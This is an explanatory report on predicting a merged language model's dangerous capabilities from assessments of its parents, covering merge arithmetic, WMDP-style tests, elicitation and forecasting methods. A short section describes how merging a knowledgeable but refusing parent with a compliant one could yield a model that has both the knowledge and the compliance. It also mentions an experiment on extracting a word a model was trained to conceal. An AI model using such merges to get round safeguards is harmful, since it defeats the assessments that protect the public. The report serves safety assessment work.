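# Predicting a merged model's dangerous capabilities from assessments of its parent models

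## What merging does to a model and what a dangerous-capability assessment reports

Model merging makes a new AI model by combining the numbers inside existing ones, called its parent models, with no further training. A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Assessors test one model at a time, and a careful assessment can take specialists weeks, whereas merging models needs only a laptop. Nobody can assess every merge that hobbyists and companies make, so it would be useful to know how much can be learned about a merged model from the results for its parents.

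### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A model small enough to run on a laptop has a few billion weights, and what the model can do depends on their values.

Developers find those values by training. The first and most expensive stage, pretraining, produces a base model by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further on a smaller, narrower collection, such as worked mathematics problems or examples of polite conversation. It changes most weights very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the changes are typically within 0.002.

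Some developers keep a model's weights private and offer access only through a website or a paid connection. Others publish the weights, which is called an open-weight release, and anyone can then run, fine-tune or merge the model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One of their examples is IBM's base model Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded descendants over five generations, so an assessor who tested only the original would have tested one of 147 models.

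### The task vector and the two simplest merge rules

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) gave a name to the difference that fine-tuning makes. Take the fine-tuned model's weights, W₁, and subtract the base model's weights, W₀, position by position. The result is the task vector:

τ₁ = W₁ − W₀

If a weight is 0.500 in the base and 0.502 after fine-tuning, the task vector is +0.002 at that position. Adding the whole task vector to the base gives the fine-tuned model.

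A merge rule is a procedure for combining parents. The plainest one, linear averaging, takes a weighted average of the parents at every position:

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + αₙWₙ, where the α's add up to 1

Each α is a mixing weight that sets how much one parent contributes. Each parent equals the base plus its own task vector, so the merge can also be written W = W₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ. An even average of two parents therefore contains half of each parent's change from the base.

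Task arithmetic removes the requirement that the shares add up to 1. It sums the task vectors, multiplies by a scaling number λ, and adds the result to the base:

W = W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, this is the even average again. With λ = 1, the merge adds every parent's change at full size. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) used this setting in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* to combine up to twelve public fine-tunes of the same base.

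Models often still work after such crude arithmetic, though it could easily wreck them. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an image model for eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs, then added the task vectors together. Merges of two kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Labelling images is very different from planning a cyberattack, so these percentages don't indicate how much of a dangerous capability would survive a merge. But they do show that merging doesn't necessarily dilute each parent's skills in proportion to the number of parents.

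### SLERP, TIES and DARE

Three more rules turn up constantly in the model descriptions on Hugging Face. SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats each parent's weights as an arrow and swings from one arrow to the other along an arc, where averaging would cut straight across. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the formula, in which Ω is the angle between the arrows and t runs from 0 (all first parent) to 1 (all second parent):

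W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W₂

SLERP follows the arc to preserve length. For two arrows of length 1 at right angles, the straight-line midpoint has length 0.71, while the midpoint on the arc has length 1. SLERP merges two parents at a time, and people usually apply it layer by layer.

For fine-tunes of one base, the angle Ω is normally tiny, and as it shrinks the formula approaches plain averaging. In a small experiment consistent with this, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024, *Arcee's MergeKit*) merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2, both descended from the Llama 2 base. The SLERP and linear merges scored within half a percentage point of each other on six tests.

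TIES (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) changes more, with a step for each of two ways that parents interfere with each other. One parent's important change can be averaged with another parent's noise, or two parents can change the same weight in opposite directions, so that their changes cancel out.

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes, ignoring sign, and reset the others to zero. The default recipe keeps the top 20%.
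2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the changes that survived. If the total is positive, the elected sign is plus; if negative, minus.
3. Average. For each weight, take the mean of only those surviving changes that have the elected sign. Zeros do not count towards the mean.

The merge is then the base plus λ times the result, with λ = 1 by default.

The made-up example in the table shows how far this differs from averaging. The base model has only five weights, and two parents have changed them by much larger amounts than real ones so that the sums are easy to follow. Trimming here keeps each parent's three largest changes, because keeping 20% of five would leave only one.

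| Weight | Parent A | Parent B | Even average | A trimmed | B trimmed | Elected sign | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | + | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | + | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | + | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | + | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

At the first weight, averaging nearly halves parent A's large change, while TIES keeps all of it. At the second weight, the parents' changes have opposite signs, so averaging nearly cancels them, while TIES keeps all of parent B's change and discards parent A's. If a dangerous capability of parent A depended on the first weight, the TIES merge would retain more of it than the averaged merge. If it depended on the second, the TIES merge would lose it, and the weight would move in the opposite direction from parent A's change. It is impossible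 to tell from the parents' test scores which case applies.

Merges described by the same rule name can also use different arithmetic. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the third step as in the original, but the formula in Hitit and colleagues divides by the number of all parents, including those whose change has dropped out. In the example, this gives 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35 for the first three weights, half the original figures. Hitit and colleagues also set λ to 0.1. An assessor who reads "TIES merge" in a model's description therefore still needs the settings and the software version.

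Yu and colleagues' DARE ("drop and rescale") prepares task vectors for another rule to combine. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, then multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, roughly one entry in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The rescaling offsets the deletions on average, so the expected output of each multiplication inside the model stays the same.

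Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the weight changes from fine-tuning, and 99% in the largest models, with little effect on mathematics and coding scores. Without rescaling the remaining changes, deleting even 30% or 40% did noticeable damage. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. However, DARE failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where weight changes reach about 0.03. A parent that acquired hazardous biology through long additional training on scientific papers would probably resemble those models, so the reassuring results for lightly fine-tuned parents shouldn't be extended to it. Because the deletions are random, two people who follow the same DARE recipe get different weights unless they also use the same random seed.

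### Why parents usually share a base model

All these formulas match weights by position, so the parents need the same architecture, with the same layers of the same sizes. The weights at each position must also serve the same function in each parent. The order of units inside a layer is arbitrary, and swapping two units together with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Two models that start training from different random values end up with different orderings, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tunes of the same base model inherit its ordering. Methods for realigning separately trained models exist, but Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these were not yet as widely adopted or as successful as merging models with a common start.

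A shared base also keeps the parents' weights close together. Song and Zheng quote a standard inequality for the even average of two parents. If the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) has a curvature of at most L, the merge's loss exceeds the parents' average loss by no more than L/8 times the squared distance between their weights. A merge of close parents should therefore still work, which is useful to know when making one. But an assessor worries that the merge will work too well at something harmful, and an upper limit on its loss doesn't rule that out. Loss is also an average over text rather than a score on a dangerous task, and L is hard to measure for a model with billions of weights.

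### What a merge costs and how many there are

Merging takes little computing power or effort because it involves no training. MergeKit, an open-source toolkit described by Goddard and colleagues, loads only the pieces of each model it needs at a given moment, so it runs on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor. The user writes a short settings file naming the parents, the merging rule and the mixing weights. A web version takes only a few clicks. Fine-tuning requires custom code and careful tuning, as Crisostomi (2026) points out in *Model Merging*, whereas a merge may only require choosing a few mixing weights.

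Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the newest count of merges in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and built a family tree of the 685,139 whose origins they could trace. About 2% of those (14,455) were merges.

That number could be too low or too high. It relies on what uploaders declare, and most of the 2.5 million records gave no usable information about parents. Private merges never reach the site. But the label also covers some models that are not merges in the sense used here. The paper's own example, an NVIDIA model, joins an image-reading component to a language model, which is closer to connecting two models than to averaging them. Crisostomi repeats a much higher figure, that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were merges. Hugging Face retired that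 ranking in 2025, however, and the share reflects what people entered in a contest more than what they build now.

The supply of possible parents matters more than the number of finished merges. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about 180 to 210 added each day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own count is above 300,000. Many of these models differ in size or are compressed copies, so most pairs would not merge. But even a small compatible group allows many merges. The twelve fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues gathered for each base allow 4,083 different combinations of two or more parents, before counting different merging rules and mixing weights.

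### How a dangerous-capability assessment works

Assessors usually begin with questions that are quick to mark. The best-known set is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The set tests dangerous knowledge by proxy, because publishing questions about how to build weapons would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues instead asked about material that is related to it or leads up to it, reasoning that a model strong on this material is probably strong on the dangerous material too. A high WMDP score shows that a model can pick out correct facts, but not that it could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work.

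Assessors also use longer hands-on tasks. In cybersecurity, they give the model a command line and a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and count how often it finds a hidden file. In biology, they ask it to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, or they compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. These tasks are closer than multiple-choice questions to what a malicious user would need, but they are slower and more expensive to run, and a single early mistake can make an attempt fail.

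The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or training an assessor uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task when given only the question but succeed with a worked example, a code interpreter and ten attempts. If weak elicitation leads an assessor to underestimate a parent model, any forecast for its merges based on that score will start too low.

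Finally, the assessor compares the results with a threshold. Developers tend to define thresholds by effects in the world. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set the "High" level for biology at meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. No test measures that directly, so assessors have to judge which combination of scores would indicate it, usually leaving some room for error. They then report whether these weights, with this much elicitation, fell below or above the threshold. This is a narrower claim than saying the model is safe.

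### Ability and safeguard behaviour

A model can fail to help with an attack because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but refuses. The tendency to refuse or avoid harmful requests is called safeguard behaviour, and developers instil it mostly through fine-tuning. Tests can mistake refusal for inability if the marking software records a refusal as a wrong answer. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP largely avoid this problem because the software can compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D without needing a written reply. For the same reason, a WMDP score provides almost no information about refusals.

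Arithmetic on a model's weights can change its behaviour while barely affecting its ability. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Toxic language is different from refusal, and GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a modern model's safeguards.

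Two models that each pass an assessment could produce a merge that should not pass. One parent might be expert in virology but reliably refuse dangerous requests, while the other, fine-tuned to write uncensored fiction, refuses nothing but knows little biology. An assessor could reasonably pass the first because of its safeguards and the second because it lacks the knowledge. Their merge might have the first parent's knowledge and the second's compliance. Abilities can combine in a similar way. Merging a Japanese-language model with mathematics models produced a model that was good at mathematics in Japanese.

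### One set of weights and another

Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the Llama 2 chat model using several methods. On MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, Meditron-7B scored 24.07% and the chat model scored 35.45%. The TIES merge scored 32.27%, between its parents, while the SLERP merge scored 36.91%, above both. Combining DARE with TIES gave 27.56%. Merges of the same two parents therefore differed by more than nine points on the same test, depending on the method. Meditron-7B's own score is about what guessing would give, which suggests that the test failed to elicit what the model had learned.

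This example covers one pair of small models from 2023, and the questions are harmless. But they use WMDP's format, and the arithmetic does not distinguish knowledge of drug doses from knowledge of pathogens. An assessor who had tested only the two parents would have had accurate scores for both but no assessment of any merge. This practical difficulty comes before the question of who is legally required to reassess the merges, because an assessment describes only one set of weights and a merge has different weights.

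## Stating what is to be predicted and what would count as a bound

An assessor can test a prediction such as "these merges will be no more dangerous than their parents" only after specifying which merges it covers, which dangerous capabilities it concerns, and which tests will measure them. The assessor has to make these choices before building any merges, because afterwards it is too easy to explain away a bad result by calling the merge unusual or the test unfair.

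### Fixing the scope

The list of parents has to be complete, because what a model contributes to a merge depends on the models it is merged with. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged adapters, which are small sets of weight changes applied to a base model. One adapter made a Qwen model give harmful answers to a wide range of unrelated questions. An even mix with another adapter that had the same fault kept 95% of this behaviour, while an even mix with a harmless adapter kept 1%. These figures describe a tendency rather than an ability, but an assessor who knew only the first adapter could not have predicted either one.

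The prediction should also specify the merge rules and their settings, since merges of the same two medical and chat models differed by more than nine points depending on the rule. The range of mixing weights needs particular care because weights that add up to more than 1, as in the task-arithmetic merges by Hitit and colleagues, produce a model that overshoots every average of the parents. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), an experiment with a small decision-making model, combined four specialists at 0.5 each, a total of 2. That merge kept 75% of the specialists' gains with no loss of general accuracy, although the 75% is probably too high because the experimenters chose the setting on the same questions they used to score it. The merge failed at a weight of 1 each. A prediction limited to averages would not have covered either merge. The prediction should also state whether it covers negative weights,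 which subtract a parent's changes.

"Biology" and "hacking" are too vague to describe the capability being predicted. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends naming the harmful outcome, the threshold, the person attempting it and the obstacle the model would remove. In its example, one study found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet, but a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work found no significant effect on whether they completed it. A forecast that a model would help non-experts could therefore be right about writing the protocol and wrong about completing the laboratory work.

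Finally, parents and merges need equally good elicitation. If a parent gets one attempt at each problem and the merge gets ten, the merge may look more capable for that reason alone. Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. Hitit and colleagues used the same default test settings for every model and left out the formatting that chat models are trained to use, which may have lowered some parents' scores more than those of their merges. It is safer to give every model the same budget for finding prompts and tools that suit it.

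### Four claims, from strictest to loosest

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Parent A reliably answers 60 of them and parent B reliably answers 50. Both reliably answer 30 of the same questions, so between them the parents can answer 80. The table shows four claims an assessor could make about every merge within the agreed scope.

| Claim about the merge's score | In the example | What would refute it |
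|---|---|---|
| It lies between the parents' scores | 50% to 60% | A merge below 50% or above 60% |
| It does not exceed the best parent's score | At most 60% | A merge above 60% |
| It does not exceed the per-question best-parent score | At most 80% | A merge above 80% |
| It does not exceed the best parent's score plus a margin, here 25 points | At most 85% | A merge above 85% |

Each claim allows every result that the one above it allows, so each is harder to refute. This holds for the last claim only if the margin is large enough. A margin of 10 points would give a limit of 70%, which is stricter than the per-question limit. The limit also has to stay below the level that would cause concern. If that level is 75%, a limit of 85% may well be true but doesn't help anyone decide whether the merged model is a concern.

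A single merged model can refute any of these claims if it exceeds the claimed limit by more than chance would explain. On 200 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a merged model that scores 41% doesn't refute a limit of 40%.

Merged models often score between their parents. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, combined an instruction-following Qwen2.5 model with its mathematics and coding siblings under five merge rules. Most results on the main tests fell between the parents. On narrower subtasks, some merges beat both parents, most often with SLERP, while TIES merges often did worse than both. A merge that scores below both parents refutes the strictest claim, but it isn't a concern when assessing dangerous capabilities.

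The best-parent claim would be more useful, but it regularly fails for ordinary skills. When Hitit and colleagues added pairs of task vectors, 52% of the merges had a higher average score than the best of all twelve fine-tunes. With six or more parents, 75% did. The gains were small, averaging about 1% or less, and one of the four base models accounted for most of the failures to beat the best fine-tune. Each merge was compared with the best of all twelve fine-tunes, even if that one was not among its parents, so the share that beat their own best parent must be at least as high.

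Some of these apparent gains may come from undoing damage done by fine-tuning. The base version of Qwen3 4B averaged 55.3%, compared with 54.5% for the best of its twelve fine-tunes, so a merge could beat every parent just by recovering some of the base model's performance. An assessor should therefore test the base model as well, especially if a parent's fine-tuning might have suppressed hazardous knowledge that the base still has.

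Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, merged a finance model with a mathematics model (each already blended with the base model) and tested the result on 18 financial tasks. The merged model averaged 38.9%, against 36.5% for the better parent. It also beat a stricter baseline, the better parent chosen separately for each task, by 2 points on average. These results are for the best of nine settings, so a typical setting would have done worse.

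Two neighbouring questions from their tests illustrate the per-question claim. On one, the merge found the right figures in a financial report and subtracted them correctly, although neither parent had solved it. On the next, it got wrong a percentage that the mathematics parent had got right. The per-question claim can still hold when a merge answers questions that neither parent could, as long as it fails enough others that a parent got right.

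To calculate the per-question limit, write m₁ for the highest success rate any parent has on question 1, and so on up to the last question, Q:

per-question best-parent score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_Q) / Q

Luck can inflate this number badly. If twelve parents guess independently on a four-option test such as WMDP, answering each question once, at least one of them will be right on about 97% of the questions. The "limit" will then be 97%, even though each parent's true success rate on every question is 25%. The remedy is to ask each question repeatedly with the options shuffled, use half the runs to pick the best parent for that question, and use the other half to score it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found a milder version of this problem outside merging. Choosing the best way to answer each science question and scoring it on the same runs overstated the result by 4 to 5 points.

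The margin claim can hold even when the best-parent claim fails. Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether a merge could extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. Neither parent exceeded 9.5%, but the best merge reached 12.6%. That result would have broken a margin of 2 points but not one of 5. It is easy to pick a margin after seeing the result, and setting one beforehand from what fine-tuning can achieve is a separate problem.

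These experiments show that the best-parent claim is not a general law of merging. None of them tested hazardous knowledge or cyberattacks, so we can't infer from them how often the claim fails for dangerous capabilities or by how much.

### Why scores need not follow the weights

Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their abilities. A simple example is a model with only two weights, which multiplies its input by both. If parent A has weights (2, 0) and parent B has weights (0, 2), both parents output 0 for any input. Their average has weights (1, 1), so it outputs 1 for an input of 1. Averaging can also remove an ability that both parents have. With weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2), both parents output 4 for an input of 1, but their average outputs 0. Both effects are possible on a much larger scale in real models.

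*Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured this in Qwen2.5 models by applying half of one layer's change and checking how far the output was from the midpoint between the outputs with none and all of the change. Layers with larger discrepancies had larger merging errors, with a correlation of 0.97. But the inputs were eight random strings of word fragments, so the experiment shows where outputs don't change in proportion to the weights, but not whether merging makes the model better or worse at any task.

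Scoring adds another distortion. A multiple-choice answer changes only when one option's probability overtakes another's, so a small change in the weights may flip no answers or many at once. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, averaged a Qwen3 model that answers directly with one that reasons at length first. Accuracy on hard reasoning problems jumped as the reasoning model's share rose from about 0.6 to 0.7, so an assessor who tested only the even mix would have missed the jump. Some merges were more accurate than the reasoning model.

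Scores sometimes change almost linearly with the weights. When Zhou and Rodolà moved in small steps from a reconstruction built from the two parents to a model trained on both parents' tasks, success at extracting the secret word rose from 9.7% to 23.7% and never strayed more than 1.4 points from a straight line. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, by contrast, a halfway merge scored 6.9 points above the line. Crisostomi assumes that abilities combine linearly so that statistical forecasts take fewer resources, but accepts that interactions between parents may break this assumption. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it doesn't justify a limit on what a merged model can do.

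Theory about merging doesn't supply a limit either. Like the inequality for even averages, what Song and Zheng call linear mode connectivity restricts only how bad a merge can be. If two models have this property, the loss anywhere on the straight line between them is at most slightly higher than the worse model's loss.

### A task with two steps

Suppose a cyberattack has two steps, breaking into a network and then reaching a protected machine inside it. Parent A breaks in 90% of the time but reaches the machine only 10% of the time once inside. Parent B breaks in 10% of the time and, once inside, reaches the machine 90% of the time. If the two steps succeed independently, each parent completes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of attacks.

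A merged model that succeeds 70% of the time at each step completes both steps 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. That is more than five times as often as either parent, even though its success rate at each step is between the parents' rates of 10% and 90%.

| Merge's success rate at each step | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |

Even a merge that averages its parents' step scores completes 25% of attacks. In the 49% case, all four claims hold at each step, but only the margin claim can hold for the whole attack, and it would need a margin of 40 points. If the attack had two steps of each kind, each parent would complete 0.8% of attacks and the same merge would complete 24%.

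The result doesn't depend on failures at the two steps being independent. Even if the merge's failures at the two steps overlapped as little as possible, it would complete 40% of attacks. Neither parent could complete more than 10%, because each fails one of the steps 90% of the time.

Assessors therefore need scores for the steps as well as for the whole task. Whole-task runs alone can hide the strength that matters. Parent B would reach the inside of the network in only about 10 of 100 full attempts, so its skill there would hardly show. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, found this problem in security tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model seemed bad at reusing a piece of information, but in many failed runs it had never found the information. A hint raised the share of runs that found it from 65.5% to 95.4%. The same hint had the opposite effect on Gemini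 3.7 Flash, so a merge may not get stuck where its parents did.

Realistic dangerous tasks have many more than two steps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, found that frontier systems could complete some attacks but often failed at the longer chains of steps that follow a break-in. For some tasks, an assessor may be able to score only the individual steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that ethics or cost can rule out running a dangerous task from start to finish, and recommends tracking progress through milestones.

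If no merge exceeds the best parent at either step, multiplying the best step scores gives a limit of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% for the attack above. This limit is loose and holds only if the steps are independent and there is no other way to finish the task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates made by multiplying step scores with actual success rates on ten harmless multi-step tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten actual rates fell outside their margins of error. The models could reach correct answers without following the prescribed steps.

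A bound also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a model that fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, those results support, with 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on its chance of completing all four steps within 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the model does no better in real use than in the prepared tests. They also apply only to the tested model, so they don't carry over to a merge of two models that each failed every test.

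### The typical merge and the worst one

A forecast of the typical merge might be that 95% of merges in a given collection will score below 45%. A bound on the worst merge would be that none will score above 45%. The forecast can be accurate even if the bound is false. For example, if 1% of the 4,083 possible combinations of twelve parents scored above 45%, the forecast would hold, but about 41 merges would exceed the bound.

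Testing a random sample helps with the forecast much more than with the limit. If an assessor tests 60 randomly chosen combinations and none exceeds 45%, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the combinations do. About 200 combinations could still exceed 45%, even before counting different merge rules and mixing weights. Someone looking for a dangerous merge also wouldn't choose at random, but would try many and keep the most dangerous one.

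The small average gains that Hitit and colleagues report come from random combinations, up to 15 for each number of parents. But one merge of twelve Llama models improved by 13.07% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning. Its merge rule, Iso-C, was among the worst in the study, and the merge did worse than the base model on average across all sixteen tests. An assessor who used average scores to decide which merges to worry about would have ranked it near the bottom.

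Features that predict ordinary results may also fail to predict extreme ones. Ueda and colleagues found that merges of more similar parents tended to gain more over their parents' average, but similarity did not reliably predict whether a merge would beat its best parent.

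## Calculating a forecast from the parents' scores

The simplest forecast mixes the parents' scores in the same proportions as their weights. If a merge takes a share α of its weights from parent A and the rest from parent B:

forecast = α × (A's score) + (1 − α) × (B's score)

Interpolation forecasts a merged model's score as the average of its parents' scores, weighted by each parent's share of the merge. If parent A scores 60% and parent B scores 50%, the forecast is 55% for an even merge and 57% for a merge that is 70% parent A. The only scores it requires are the parents', which the assessor already has. But the forecast can never be higher than the better parent's score, so interpolation can't identify merges that will outperform both parents, which are the ones that matter most.

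### How well interpolation works

Interpolation has some support from the Qwen2.5 merges that Sigrist and Waldis presented at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, which mostly scored between their parents. They tested models with 7 billion weights on five sets of questions, covering general reasoning, competition mathematics, long stories, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. But in competition mathematics, the merges scored lower than both parents, even when one parent was a mathematics specialist.

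The parents' scores can be far apart, however. If one parent scores 20% and the other 70%, the range between them is fifty points wide. Interpolation gives a single forecast within that range, and it is the same for every merge rule, although SLERP merges did better than TIES merges in this study.

Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic properties, such as sentence structure, from the numbers in each model's last layer. When they merged the instruction-following model with the mathematics model, nearly every merging rule produced a model whose last layer held more information about word and sentence structure than either parent's. The models' rankings on these internal tests matched their rankings on ordinary tests only weakly. Although the classifiers tested for linguistic properties rather than hazardous knowledge, the result suggests that a merge can score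 between its parents and still contain information that the test didn't bring out. Better elicitation might then raise the merge's score by more than it would raise the parents' scores.

### Learning from other models in the family

An assessor can also forecast the merged model's result on each question separately. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that averages the results of a model's immediate relatives on each question. For a merge with two parents, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 100% if both parents got the question right, 50% if one did and 0% if neither did.

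Tamura and colleagues compared the forecasts with the real scores of 18 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, nine of which were merges. The correlation was 0.367, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. On individual tests, it was 0.612 for reasoning about long stories and 0.433 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.175 for following precise instructions. They suggest that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a great deal, while specialised knowledge stays closer to the parents'. If that also holds for hazardous knowledge, such knowledge would be easier to forecast than behaviour that depends on how a model responds to instructions.

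Their second method did better by learning from many models at once. It gives each model a short list of numbers describing its abilities, and each question a matching list. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success. During fitting, it adds a penalty for every pair of directly related models u and v:

penalty = ½ × (squared distance between u's list and v's list)

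This pulls a merge's list towards its parents' lists, while other models' results show how abilities tend to vary within the family. The correlation rose to 0.719. The advantage was much smaller on 200 models from many families, where the correlation was 0.579, against 0.523 for simple averaging.

These correlations are of limited use to an assessor because they don't measure how close the forecasts are to the real scores. Suppose the forecasts for three merges are 30%, 35% and 40%, and the real scores are 50%, 55% and 60%. The correlation is 1, yet every merge scores 20 points higher than forecast. Tamura and colleagues chose correlation because they wanted to help developers find promising models, which only requires ranking them correctly. An assessor needs to know whether a merge will cross a threshold, which depends on its actual score.

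Neither method uses the mixing weights. Simple averaging gives two merges of the same parents the same forecast, even if one is 90% parent A and the other is 90% parent B. Also, half of the 18 test models were fine-tunes rather than merges, so the correlations for merges alone could be higher or lower.

### Item response theory and MERGE³

Item response theory is a statistical method that testing organisations use for exams such as the SAT. It estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is, using only the record of who got what right. The version relevant here gives the probability of a correct answer as:

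P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a·γ − β

In this formula, γ is a list of the model's abilities, a is a list showing how much the question draws on each ability, and β is the question's difficulty. The product a·γ multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The formula gives x, the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of success, 1 to 73%, 4 to 98% and −2 to 12%.

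Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, applied this to merging in order to make the search for good merges cheaper. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate every question's a and β from the answers of many public models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.
2. Have each parent answer the whole test, and estimate its abilities. Mencattini and colleagues use 15 numbers per model.
3. Build the merge and have it answer a small random sample of the questions, such as 20.
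4. Assume that the merge's abilities are a linear combination of its parents', γ = c₁γ₁ + c₂γ₂, and find the values of c₁ and c₂ that best fit the merge's answers.
5. Use those values to predict the merge's success on the questions it hasn't answered.

The last step combines the observed and predicted results into a score for the whole test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the merged model gets 12 of its 20 sample questions right, and the formula predicts 50% success on the other 980. The basic estimate counts each question once, giving 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 50% = 50.2%. A second version averages this estimate with the sample score, giving 55.1%, so that the 20 real answers have much more influence in case the formula fits badly.

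MERGE³ shortens the test of a merge that already exists. It doesn't forecast how an unbuilt merge will perform, because its third step requires answers from the merge. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are different from the mixing weights in the merge's recipe. To forecast a merge before building it, an assessor could use the mixing weights as coefficients, but the published errors don't show how accurate that would be.

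In his thesis, Crisostomi, a co-author of MERGE³, reports the average errors. The table compares the second version of the estimate with a standard method that works out the merged model's abilities from its own answers, without using the parents' abilities.

| Test | Average error of MERGE³, in points | Average error without the parents' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 4.0 | 4.9 |
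| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Knowing the parents' abilities reduced the error by only about one point on average. Adjusting the balance between sample and formula for each test, using only the parents' answers, reduced the average errors to between 1.8 and 5.7 points, though individual errors can be larger. If an assessor's limit is 45%, a merged model with an estimated score of 41% could exceed it even if the error is only average-sized.

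The evidence also comes from only six merges. Mencattini and colleagues chose them because they were already on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which also supplied the question difficulties. People tend to submit merges to a public ranking when the merges work well, so we can probably learn little from these six about merges that behave strangely. Three of the six have SLERP in their names and are probably close to plain averages, whereas MERGE³ also searches for merges with TIES, which departs further from averaging.

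The lower errors don't prove that abilities combine linearly, because two coefficients are much easier to estimate from 20 answers than 15 separate abilities are. A method that makes a rough assumption can therefore outperform a more flexible one, even if the assumption is wrong. Mencattini and colleagues also prove that their estimate approaches the merge's true score as the sample grows, but the proof assumes that abilities combine linearly.

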